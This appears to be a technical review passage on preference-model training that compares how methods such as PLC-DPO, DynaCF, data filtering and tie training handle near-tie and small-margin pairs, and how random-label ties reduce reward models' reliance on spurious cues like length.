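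*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds a separate category for ties. It divides each pair's weight among three possibilities: the label is right, the label is wrong, or the pair has no clear direction. The weight on a tie pushes the margin toward zero, so the method can neutralize a near-tie without reversing its label.

In practice the categories overlap. On MultiPref, the average tie weight rose in the expected order, but only slightly, from 0.081 for unanimous pairs to 0.090 for diverging pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called ties. The method also measures each margin relative to the average margin in recent training. If that average is 1, a pair with a margin of 1 looks like a tie, and a pair with a margin of zero counts as evidence of a wrong label because it is below average. Cho and colleagues caution that the weights guide training but don't prove which labels are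 wrong.

In Luo and colleagues' test with 10–30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance. Language models trained with both methods still beat one trained with plain DPO on clean labels, winning about 54% of comparisons. With no labels flipped, they won about 53% and 54%. Much of the methods' benefit may therefore come from softening the training signal in general, so a good win rate isn't evidence that a method has found the errors.

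### Softer targets for small margins

Dynamic target margins soften the signal from a label without determining whether the label is wrong. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, give the example of two answers about relieving work stress. One suggests hiking at weekends and scores 0.9, and the other suggests stretching during breaks and scores 0.8. A label that favours hiking does not justify forcing the scores far apart.

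Some training methods ask the chosen response to lead by a fixed target, γ, using the loss

−log(1 / (1 + exp(−(m − γ)))).

Sun and colleagues vary the target γ, setting it lower for small-margin pairs and higher for pairs the model already separates well. A penalty keeps the targets from differing too much. If the usual target is 1, lowering it to 0.5 for a pair with equal scores reduces that pair's push from 0.73 to 0.62. The method still trains on the pair's original label and never reverses it.

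The paper describes this as adaptive label smoothing, which treats a label as slightly uncertain, and more uncertain when the margin is small. The paper's derivation assumes that the change in γ is much smaller than the margin, so it doesn't cover pairs with margins near zero.

The method also cannot distinguish a near-tie from a pair that people agree on but the model scores with a small margin. For example, a model that hasn't yet learned to recognize a factual error may give the correct and incorrect answers similar scores. Lowering the target then weakens the label that could teach it the difference. This does less harm than FA-DPO, which could ignore or reverse that label.

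Sun and colleagues added the method to SimPO, a relative of DPO with a fixed target, and raised its average benchmark score for all four language models they tested. For Mistral 7B, the gain was 2.1 points with the original labels, 1.4 with 10% of labels flipped and 1.6 with 20% flipped. The gain should have grown with the flip rate if the main benefit were better handling of wrong labels. These results are also weak evidence about human near-ties, because a reward model supplied the labels and the researchers paired only the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses to each prompt.

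## What is lost when unstable pairs are filtered out or given less weight

Softer targets leave close pairs in the training data. Some developers instead discard these pairs, and some training methods sharply cut the weight of any pair whose ranking changes under harmless edits. How much is lost depends on what the reward model could have learned from the affected pairs.

### The information in one comparison

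Statisticians measure how much a label can teach by its Fisher information. Suppose that responses A and B differ by x in some feature, such as length, and that the reward model multiplies this difference by a weight w, so the margin contains the term wx. Let y be 1 if the annotator chooses A and 0 otherwise, and let p be the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing A. The log-probability of the label then changes with w at the rate

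(y − p)x.

If the weight is right, this rate averages zero over many labels. Its variance is the Fisher information:

p(1 − p)x².

Information adds up over independent labels, and the standard error of the estimated weight is about one divided by the square root of the total information. With x = 1, 400 labels give a standard error of 0.1 if the pairs are evenly split and 0.5 if they have a 99% preference.

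The table shows the first factor, p(1 − p). The last column gives its value when 10% of labels are swapped at random, assuming the model accounts for the swaps.

| Share choosing A | Clean labels | 10% of labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.035 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0007 |

Random labeling errors remove about a third of the information in a near-tie, but more than nine tenths of the information in a pair with a 99% preference. In a pair like that, only the rare choices of the worse response show how strong the preference is, and errors quickly outnumber them. Label noise is therefore a poor reason to discard near-ties in particular.

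Near-ties can teach a reward model a lot. Their labels push the scores in opposite directions, but these pushes largely cancel only if the model's weights are right. If the model gives length too much weight, the longer response will win fewer near-ties than the model predicts, and the surplus of labels for shorter responses will correct the weight.

The second factor, x², can undo this advantage. Two almost identical responses are a near-tie, but x is close to zero for every feature, so the label provides almost no information. The most useful near-ties have large differences that offset each other, as when one response is clearer and the other more accurate. If only one feature matters, differences cannot offset each other, so a near-tie must have a small x. The most informative pair then has a preference of about 92%.

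How much information a developer loses by discarding close pairs depends on how widely the true margins vary. Suppose the margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, and the size of x is unrelated to the margin. The closest 30% of pairs then contain about 59% of the information about w. Discarding them raises the standard error by 56%, whereas discarding a random 30% raises it by 20%. If the standard deviation of the margins is 1, the closest 30% contain only 36% of the information.

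Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested whether this calculation helps to choose which pairs to label. They compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using an existing reward model in place of annotators. The best rules maximised the determinant of the information matrix, which extends the formula above to many features. These rules did better than both choosing the pairs closest to 50% and choosing those with the largest difference in score. Closeness to 50% was not enough by itself, as the x² factor implies. The rule that chose the pairs closest to 50% improved most when they allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts, perhaps because that pool contains more pairs with similar scores and very different features.

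### When the labels on near-ties mislead

The formula assumes the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. If annotators break ties by choosing the longer response, their labels on near-ties give a precise but wrong estimate of the weight, and more labels make it more precise without correcting it. This habit distorts the estimate less on clear pairs, where few annotators need a tie-breaker.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of such annotators' choices as η + βΔ, where Δ is the real difference in reward, β is the annotator's attention and η is a default leaning. Each label then carries β²p(1 − p) of information about Δ, where p is the probability of the choice, so halving attention at a fixed p leaves a quarter of the information. As with value and noise in Thurstone's model, the labels identify only the sum η + βΔ, not η, β and Δ separately.

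Near-ties are therefore worth keeping if their labels reflect the annotators' real judgments and the responses really differ. A developer may be right to discard them if the annotators broke ties by habit, but a flip in the reward model's ranking doesn't show that the annotators did this.

### How DynaCF lowers the weight of unstable pairs

*DynaCF* uses flips and margin shifts to decide how much each pair should count. It works in four steps:

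1. Before training, fixed rules produce several edited versions of each chosen response. The rules remove headings and bullets, trim repetition, tone down confident or flattering phrases, and shorten the response if it is much longer than the rejected one. Edits to maths and code must keep every number.
2. For the first 5% of training, the reward model learns from the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.
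3. After that, the current model scores the original pair and its edited versions at each step. Write m for the original margin and m′ for the margin after an edit. The pair's sensitivity is

   s = average of |m − m′| + μ × share of edits with m′ < 0,

   where μ is the flip penalty.
4. The method multiplies the pair's loss by the weight

   max(0.1, 1 − s).

The method uses the edited responses only to measure sensitivity, and it doesn't remove any pair entirely from the dataset. A pair without a usable edit keeps its full weight.

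The researchers trained two Qwen3 reward models on HelpSteer3 and tested them on three benchmarks, including RM-Bench. Each Hard pair in RM-Bench contains a better response written plainly and a worse one written in a more elaborate style.

| Benchmark | 4B, Bradley–Terry | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, Bradley–Terry | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 91.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 41.3% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 54.4% |
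| RM-Bench overall | 69.0% | 73.1% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| RewardBench | 83.2% | 85.5% | 86.9% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5% | 66.1% | 67.9% | 68.0% |

The gains are largest where style favors the worse response, as expected if the method reduces reliance on shortcuts. On the Hard pairs, the smaller model's accuracy rose from below chance to chance level. The larger model gained less, and its score on RewardBench 2 hardly changed. The paper does not report variation across repeated runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

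### Testing the weights on invented pairs

Whether DynaCF can distinguish a near-tie from a shortcut depends on μ, the amount added to a pair's sensitivity when an edit flips the preference. When μ is 1, a pair whose margin moves from 0.1 to −0.1 has a sensitivity of 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 and gets the minimum weight of 0.1. A pair whose margin moves from 3 to 2.4 doesn't flip, so its sensitivity is only 0.6 and its weight is 0.4.

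The second pair moved three times as far as the first, which is better evidence of a shortcut, yet it keeps four times the weight. The first pair flipped mainly because it started close to zero. Without the flip penalty, the first pair would have a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.4. The second pair gets more weight only when the penalty μ exceeds 0.4.

The paper gives the minimum weight and the strength of the reweighting, but it doesn't state the value of μ in its main text or appendices. The ablations vary the minimum weight, the strength, the warm-up length and the editing rules, but not μ. Readers therefore can't tell how much near-ties were down-weighted when the published models were trained.

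Another problem is that the flip term counts any edited margin below zero, even if the original margin was already negative. Suppose the model ranks a pair against its label, with a margin of −0.5, and an edit leaves the margin unchanged. The pair hasn't flipped, but with μ = 1 its sensitivity is 1 and its weight drops to 0.1.

Some of these pairs have wrong labels, and lowering their weight helps. Others are the counterexamples most useful for training a model that relies on a shortcut. If the model gives higher scores to long answers and annotators chose a short, correct answer over a long, wrong one, the shortcut will make the margin negative, and the method will give less weight to the label that could correct it.

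The earlier example shows how large this effect could be. In it, the longer response wins 60% of the time and the model gives length a weight of 0.41. Suppose each pair has one edit. If annotators chose the longer response, the edit trims it to the length of the other. If they chose the shorter one, the edit removes some bold type, which doesn't affect the model's score. With μ = 1, every pair in which the shorter response won gets a weight of 0.1, and the model's weight on length settles at about 0.84, twice its original value. If the shorter responses contain nothing to edit, the pairs they won keep their full weight, and the model's weight on length falls to about 0.19.

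The gain on RM-Bench Hard suggests that the helpful effect was stronger in practice. Counting a flip only if the margin was positive before the edit is a simple change that would remove the risk, but the near-tie in the first example would still have a weight of 0.1. The formula also treats a shift of 0.9 as equally serious whatever the spread of the model's scores. Dividing each shift by the typical shift from control edits would help with this.

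### The damage from wrong weights

An ablation in *DynaCF* shows that poorly chosen weights can be worse than none. With fixed weights based on each pair's sensitivity before training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 66.4% on RM-Bench, compared with 69.0% for ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Calculating the weights once after the warm-up gave 67.7%. Recalculating them repeatedly gave between 70.6% and 73.1%, with higher scores for more frequent recalculation.

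The researchers' explanation is that early in training, a model has not yet formed the preferences that will reveal its shortcuts. Weighting pairs by their early scores can therefore treat reliable pairs as suspect and suppress useful signals. This is plausible because a reward model starts with a new output layer, so its first scores mean little. About half the pairs should begin with a negative margin, and a large flip penalty would reduce their weights almost at random.

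The result shows that giving the wrong pairs low weights can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show that those pairs were near-ties. HelpSteer3 includes divided votes, so the researchers could check whether pairs with close votes receive lower weights than pairs annotators agree on. They could also shuffle the weights among pairs at each step. If the shuffled weights worked nearly as well, the benefit would come from weaker training overall, not from finding shortcuts.

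### The case for filtering

Filtering can produce large gains. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some preference pairs are too difficult for a given language model and make DPO training worse. To measure difficulty, they split the data in half, trained a model on each half and calculated its loss on the other, then averaged the results over three random splits. Different models, and models trained on different samples, learned the pairs in a similar order, so difficulty is not just an accident of one run.

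They then trained only on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. The table compares this with DPO on all pairs. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, and its length-controlled version adjusts for the judge's bias towards long answers. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Model and test | All pairs | Easiest half |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1% | 27.1% |
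| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 12.5% | 28.9% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 54.8% | 48.8% |

The improvement on general prompts is too large to dismiss, and wrong labels don't seem to be the main reason for it. When Gao and colleagues flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of a smaller dataset, performance still fell once training reached those pairs. But near-ties would give the same result, because their labels are evenly split.

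The effect of model size suggests that many difficult pairs carry a real preference. The best share of the data to use rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. A larger model can learn subtle preferences that a smaller one misses, but it would have no such advantage on pairs that were labeled at random.

Maths problems were common among the difficult pairs that filtering removed, and accuracy on GSM8K fell for all four models tested. Gao and colleagues attribute part of Mistral's fall to correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought Mistral's accuracy back to 28.6%.

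Filtering may also have favoured length. The raw win rates rose more than the length-controlled ones, and the researchers acknowledge that their method leans toward longer responses. If the models used to measure difficulty rely on length, pairs will look easy when the longer response won and hard when the shorter one did. Removing the hard pairs would then remove the examples showing that a longer response isn't always better.

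### Cutting 148,764 pairs to 1,815

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) varied how far apart two answers' ratings had to be for the answers to form a training pair. Llama 3.1 8B wrote several answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o rated these and one of its own from 0 to 6. The team trained Llama on the resulting pairs with a DPO loss and repeated the process twice. The win rates are against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.

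| Minimum rating gap | Pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average rating of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 36.6% | 41.2% | 3.70 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 37.7% | 42.9% | 3.39 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 39.0% | 43.5% | 2.01 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 37.4% | 41.0% | 1.42 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 38.1% | 41.9% | 0.92 |

Removing almost 99% of the pairs made no clear difference. The differences between rows are small compared with the uncertainty of up to 1.9 points in each raw win rate, and each row comes from one training run.

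This is good evidence that a developer can drop close pairs in this kind of training with little loss in performance. It is weaker evidence that close pairs are worthless, because the number of pairs seems to matter little here, whatever their gap. In another experiment, Tsai and colleagues kept the same filter and varied how many answers the model wrote per prompt. The number of pairs ranged from 6,733 to 68,819, and the length-controlled win rate stayed between 43.9% and 46.0%. A random sample of 1,815 pairs from the full set might therefore have done as well as the 1,815 with the largest gaps, but the team did not test one. They also did not train a model without a minimum gap.

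Few developers have described such filters. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which describes small models that extract text from images, requires paired responses to differ by at least 200 points when the better one scores 900 or more. It explains that small gaps make the updates for the chosen and rejected responses too similar, which impairs DPO training.

Learning theory seems to support clear pairs as well. Luo and colleagues, whose parameter α describes how rare close calls are, derive a limit on how much reward is lost by picking the response that a reward model scores highest. Apart from constants, the limit is

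(squared error of the scores)^(1/(3 − 2α)).

For a squared error of 0.01, this is 0.10 if α is 1/2 and 0.22 if α is zero (no restriction on close calls). But α describes the prompts on which people will use the model. Deleting close pairs from the training data doesn't change those prompts, so the theorem doesn't show that filtering helps.

### Studies that favour keeping small-margin pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Gao and colleagues. For each pair, they calculated the implicit reward gap, which is how much DPO training had raised a language model's log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. They then trained Gemma 2 reward models with 2 billion parameters on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

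| Dataset | Smallest gaps, 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 70.5% | 68.0% | 71.1% |

Training on the small-gap pairs gave better results than training on a random sample of the same size on all five datasets, which is the relevant comparison for judging how much a model learns from each pair. The small-gap pairs outperformed the full dataset only on SHP, a set of human preferences. The gains were also uneven. On Skywork's data, training on the small-gap pairs gave 61.4% on reasoning questions, compared with 63.4% for random pairs and 83.5% for all pairs.

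Qi and colleagues ranked the pairs by the signed gap, so a gap of −3 counts as smaller than a gap of zero. Their 10% therefore starts with the pairs that the selecting model ranks most firmly against the label, and isn't limited to near-ties. The paper bases its case for small gaps on the strength of the training signal near zero and sets negative gaps aside as undesirable, but its selection rule puts negative gaps first. The study is stronger evidence for keeping pairs that are hard for a model than for keeping pairs that people consider close.

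Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, measured how close each pair was by the difference between the ratings a language model had given the two responses. When they trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three ranges of this difference, larger differences gave better results. They then trained the model with DPO on the clearer pairs, and afterwards trained it to imitate the chosen responses from the closest pairs, about a tenth of UltraFeedback, without using the rejected ones.

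This raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, and the team reports that it also worked better than discarding the close pairs. But on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, the win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. Widening the group to about half of the pairs lowered the AlpacaEval figure to 3.8%, below ordinary DPO.

Imitating the preferred response makes no use of the comparison. If two responses are almost equally good, copying the rejected one might have helped as much, but Pang and colleagues report no test of this. Their result shows that close pairs can contain useful text, but not that the preference labels on those pairs are useful, and a reward model learns only from the labels.

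### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict comes from different meanings of "difficult". A pair with a margin of zero has a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.69, while a pair that the model firmly ranks against its label, with a margin of −3, has a loss of 3.05. Pairs of the second kind are the first that Gao and colleagues discard and the first that Qi and colleagues keep. When difficulty is measured by the gap between ratings, the second kind cannot occur, because the ratings determine the label. None of these measures tests whether people are nearly indifferent.

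Qi and colleagues tested the method of Gao and colleagues, and it did worse than their own in both reward-model and DPO training. But they let every method use only 10% of the data, whereas Gao and colleagues recommend about half and found that keeping too few easy pairs hurts performance. The comparison is therefore not a fair test of filtering as Gao and colleagues recommend it.

A filter that depends on the label can also distort what it keeps. Suppose 60% of people prefer A in a certain kind of pair, and the model agrees with them. If a method gives labels for B a weight of 0.1 because they contradict the model, then 100 labels count as 60 for A and four for B. The best-fitting reward margin rises from 0.41 to 2.71, and the predicted share of people who prefer A rises from 60% to 94%. A filter that depends only on the responses makes the model's estimated weights less precise, but it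 doesn't bias them if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

The effect of filtering also depends on the training method. DPO can widen the gap between two responses by making both less likely, including the one people chose, as long as the rejected one falls faster. This is most likely to happen when the responses are similar, because lowering the probability of one also lowers the other's. A reward model doesn't have this problem, since lowering both scores by the same amount leaves the gap between them unchanged. Most of the evidence for filtering comes from DPO or similar training, while the reward-model results from Qi and colleagues favour difficult pairs. Evidence that close pairs harm DPO therefore shouldn't be applied to reward models without a test.

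Finally, the usual benchmarks can hide the loss, because a reward model can do well on RewardBench and still exaggerate small differences. A fairer experiment would use pairs that many people have judged. One reward model would train on all the pairs, a second on all but the confirmed near-ties, and a third on all but an equal number of randomly chosen pairs. The experimenter would then measure each model's accuracy on clear pairs, how closely its predicted probabilities match people's votes on new near-ties, and how far length or formatting shifts its margins.

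## Training on tied pairs to reduce shortcut reliance

Instead of filtering out pairs of equally good responses, a developer can add more of them to the training data and label them at random. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) call this tie training in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They propose it for shortcuts that persist even when every label is correct and data is unlimited.

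### How a shortcut can arise from correct labels

The analysis covers DPO on a log-linear policy, a language model in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features plus a normalising constant. When β = 1 and all weights start at zero, DPO has the same loss as the simple reward model described earlier, a logistic regression on feature differences, so the results also apply to reward models.

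The analysis assumes that some features determine quality and the rest are cues, and that changing a cue alone never changes what people prefer. It also assumes that most margins m are well below 1, so the line 1/2 + m/4 can replace the logistic curve. The line is off by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1 and by about 0.12 at a margin of 2.

Take one quality feature and one cue. Let q be the chosen response's lead in quality and d its lead in the cue. The margin is m = aq + cd, where a and c are the model's weights. With E for the average over all training pairs, the weights settle where

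a·E[q²] + c·E[qd] = 2E[q],

a·E[qd] + c·E[d²] = 2E[d].

The table gives the solutions to these equations for three invented datasets. In each, the chosen response's quality is 0.2 higher on average, and E[q²] and E[d²] are both 1.

| Dataset | E[d] | E[qd] | Weight on quality (a) | Weight on cue (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses have more of the cue | 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| The cue goes with quality | 0 | 0.5 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
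| Both, in exact balance | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |

The first two rows show the two routes to a shortcut that Moya and colleagues identify. In the first, the cue predicts the label directly. In the second, the cue is equally common in chosen and rejected responses, but its correlation with quality gives it a weight, which is negative here, so the model would penalise the cue.

The last row is an exception, where the cue gets no weight because its lead is exactly what its correlation with quality would produce (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). The theorem is stated as the weight on cues being "generically" nonzero, which excludes such exact coincidences, but the standard model of choice predicts this balance. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and depend only on quality features that the reward model measures perfectly, unlimited data would remove the shortcut. In a simulation with such labels, the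 weight on the cues overshot its predicted value and then drifted down, but it was still too high when training stopped.

Because real reward models measure quality imperfectly, they can learn a shortcut even from correct labels. Suppose a model's measure of quality contains errors, and a cue tracks true quality with independent errors of the same size. The best prediction of people's choices then gives that measure and the cue equal weight, even if people don't care about the cue. A length shortcut could plausibly arise this way, since length is easier to detect than correctness.

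The shortcut does no harm as long as the cue keeps its relationship to quality. In the first dataset, the average margin is 0.10, and the cue contributes 0.02 of that. If the cue instead becomes more common in the worse responses by the same amount, the average margin falls to 0.06. More data from the original source would make the estimated weights more precise but wouldn't correct them.

### What a tie does to the weights

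In a tie, the two responses are equally good (q = 0) but differ in the cue, so the margin is just cd. The developer either picks the "chosen" response by a coin toss or includes the pair twice, once with each label. Averaged over the two labels, the loss is

−½ log(1 / (1 + exp(−m))) − ½ log(1 / (1 + exp(m))).

This is lowest at m = 0. Its slope with respect to the cue's weight, c, is

½ · tanh(m/2) · d,

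where tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero. The slope with respect to a is zero, because the responses don't differ in quality. Training therefore moves c toward zero and exerts no direct push on a.

Random labels on tied pairs push the length weight toward zero, because the loss has a larger gradient when the model's ranking disagrees with the label than when it agrees. The earlier model adds 0.41 points to the longer response. When the random label favours the longer response, the push on the length weight is 0.40 upward. When it favours the shorter one, the push is 0.60 downward. The average push is 0.10 downward, and it reaches zero only when the length weight does.

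How far c falls depends on the share of ties and on how much the tied responses differ in the cue. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs, and let r be the average squared cue difference in the ties divided by that in the ordinary pairs. If the cue and quality are uncorrelated, tie training multiplies c by

α / (α + (1 − α)r).

With 30% ties and r = 5, this factor is 0.32. In the first dataset above, c falls from 0.20 to 0.06 and a stays at 0.40. In the second, c shrinks from −0.27 to −0.07 and a falls from 0.53 to 0.43. This drop in a is an improvement, because a would be 0.40 if the model had no access to the cue.

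The general proof, which covers several cues at once, needs an extra condition to rule out sets of ties that would strengthen the model's reliance on cues because of correlations between the cues.

### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues tested the method by training Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, to choose between two hotels. The better hotel depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven irrelevant details, including the street number, the building's age and the size of the lobby, correlated almost perfectly with quality in the 5,000 training pairs. They then tested the model on pairs where this correlation held, was absent, or was reversed so that better hotels had the less attractive details.

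Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal quality. In the "informative" ties, one hotel had the most attractive irrelevant details and the other had the least attractive. In the "uninformative" ties, these details still tracked quality, so they hardly differed between the two hotels. Ties made up 30% of the training data in both cases.

| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
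|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The extra training pairs alone cannot explain the gain, because training on informative ties gave higher accuracy on the reversed test than training on the same number of uninformative ones. Only some of the ties need to be informative. Accuracy on the reversed test was 81.7% when one in ten ties was informative. In a separate series of runs, making ties 10% of the data raised that accuracy by 11.4 points.

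But the model still relied somewhat on the irrelevant details after tie training. Its accuracy was almost ten points lower without the correlation than with it. If the model had ignored those details completely, its accuracy should have been about the same on all three tests, assuming that the pairs were equally hard.

The team also trained a small neural network to score artificial items. A fixed random transformation mixed the quality features with the cues, so the network received neither directly. The setup strongly favored shortcuts, because the strongest cue tracked quality more closely than the quality features did. On the reversed test, the network's accuracy stayed at about 25%, far below chance, even as the training set grew to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%. Ties made little difference in small training sets, where the main source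 of error was too little data.

### Choosing which ties to use

Ties are much more useful for training when the model gives the two responses very different scores. If it gives them the same score, training on the tie doesn't move the weights, because the slope above contains the factor ½ · tanh(m/2), which is then zero. This factor is 0.02 at a margin of 0.1, 0.23 at a margin of 1 and 0.45 at a margin of 3, close to its limit of 0.5.

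A tie with a margin of zero helps hold a correct weight in place but gives the model nothing to correct. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that evenly split pairs carry the most information, because that calculation concerns how firmly a label fixes a weight, whereas the slope concerns how far the weight has to move.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this fact to choose ties. They train a model on ordinary pairs, use it to score a pool of ties, and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. In these pairs, the model favors one response although people have little or no preference, which suggests that it relies on a shortcut. The researchers then train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

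They also tested a more elaborate method that estimates each tie's effect on the model's reliance on cues, including how the other weights would readjust. In a linear simulation, these estimates had the right sign for 99.8% of ties, including some ties that increased reliance. The margin is much cheaper to compute, and if cue differences follow a suitable normal distribution, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to

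m · tanh(m/2).

A tie with a margin of 3 is then worth about six times as much as one with a margin of 1.

The main tests again used Llama 3.2 1B. In a new version of the hotel task, the researchers made ties by replacing a hotel's irrelevant details with those of another hotel. In a second task, the model had to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones, and during training the safe ones nearly always contained more blue diamond emojis. Each tie in this task paired a safe response with the same response without its diamonds. The table gives accuracy when the researchers reversed or removed the correlation.

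| Ties added | Hotels, reversed | Hotels, removed | Emojis, reversed | Emojis, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.1% | 92.9% | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

Without ties, the model got only 30.5% of the reversed hotel pairs right. The columns with the correlation removed matter because a model that had learned to dislike the cue would do well on the reversed test but not on these. Selecting by margin worked about as well as the more elaborate method on hotels and better on emojis. Selection also helped in a single run with a larger model, Qwen3 4B, which scored 62.6% on the reversed hotel pairs with 500 selected ties and 27.2% with 500 random ones.

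Training on all 2,000 ties reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6% on emoji pairs with the original correlation. Some loss is expected, since the diamonds did predict the label in those pairs.

Continuing to train the model that had already learned the shortcut worked better than training a new one when there were few ties, but worse when there were many. With the 100 largest-margin hotel ties, continued training reached 67.3% accuracy on the reversed test, compared with 55.9% for a new model. With all 2,000 ties, continued training reached 80.2% and a new model 95.3%. Continued training on all 2,000 also raised the average squared margin on held-out ties from 27.4 to 32.8, while the new model's was 0.5. Accuracy can therefore improve while the model remains just as sensitive to the cue, so developers should check both accuracy and margins on held-out ties.

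### Neutral pairs and penalties for named cues

Selective Tie Learning makes its ties by editing known cues. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes Crome, a method that makes ties without having to name any cue. Crome takes two answers to one question, pairs them with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. For example, two answers about removing wine stains are equally useless to someone who asked about Wimbledon, however much they differ in length or polish. The reward model learns to give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred.

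RRM, an earlier method for training reward models, similarly pairs responses written for other prompts. Moya and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't cover such pairs, because responses to different prompts generally differ in the features that determine quality as well as in cues. If a reward model rewards clear writing whatever the question, training on a neutral pair could weaken that preference along with its preference for length. A flexible model might also learn that off-topic answers are equally bad and still favour long answers that are on topic.

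Crome partly guards against the first problem by also using a language model to improve or degrade one aspect of an answer, such as its factual accuracy, and training the reward model to prefer the better version. Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, and accuracy in the safety category by up to 13.2%. These gains come from both kinds of added pair, so they don't measure the value of the neutral pairs alone.

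Instead of training on ties, a developer can penalise the reward model for relying on a cue named in advance. One such penalty uses maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much two distributions differ by comparing data points with a similarity function called a kernel. For length, the penalty could compare the scores of short and long responses. But if longer responses are better on average, making their scores alike would also remove a real difference in quality. Ties avoid this problem because they hold quality constant.

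### Finding pairs that are really tied

The theory does not include a method for finding ties. Moya and colleagues suggest editing a known cue, rewriting responses to vary several suspected cues or, if the cues are unknown, building pairs from different prompts. They also say that exact ties are unnecessary, as long as the responses differ much less in quality than in cues.

The two-feature model gives an idea of how much error is acceptable. Suppose again that ties make up 30% of the data, but that the tied responses differ slightly in quality, with a mean squared difference of 0.1, compared with 1 in ordinary pairs. In the first dataset, random labels then lower the weight on quality from 0.40 to 0.38. If the supposed ties differ in quality as much as ordinary pairs do, the weight falls to 0.28.

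Selecting ties by margin increases this risk, because a large margin may mean the model has detected a real difference that the annotators missed. Suppose 90% of the pairs labeled as ties are real ties, and their margins have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 10% are not ties, and their margins have a standard deviation of 2. Of the pairs with margins above 1 in either direction, about 60% would not be real ties. The *Selective Tie Learning* experiments avoided this problem by using constructed ties. When ties come from human judgments, a developer could collect more labels for the selected pairs before training on them.

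Biased judges are harder to deal with. Suppose that annotators treat one unit of length as worth h units of quality. They will call two responses equal when the longer one is worse by hd, so q = −hd and the margin on the supposed tie is

m = (c − ha)d.

Tie training pushes this margin to zero, while the ordinary pairs keep a from going to zero. The model therefore moves toward c = ha, where it weights length exactly as the annotators do. Tie training can reduce a reward model's excess reliance on a cue, but it can't remove a bias the model shares with the annotators who identified the ties. More careful judges would reduce h and make the ties more useful.

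### Random labels or slight preferences?

A developer who has found two nearly equal responses could ask annotators which is slightly better and train on their answers. If the annotators have no bias toward the cue, their answers would split about evenly on true ties and so correct the cue's weight just as random labels do. Unlike random labels, they would also reflect any slight difference in quality.

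The advantage of annotators' labels over random labels shrinks as the responses approach equality, and a cue can also sway a judge most easily when the call is close. If annotators pick the longer response in 60% of true ties, their labels push the length weight toward 0.41, while random labels push it toward zero. Even unbiased annotators will pick the longer response more often if the remaining differences in quality correlate with length, whereas random labels are independent of length.

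Random labels are therefore best suited to edited pairs, pairs that annotators called ties, and close comparisons where the developer suspects a tie-breaking habit. They are a weaker substitute for careful judgments of small but real differences.

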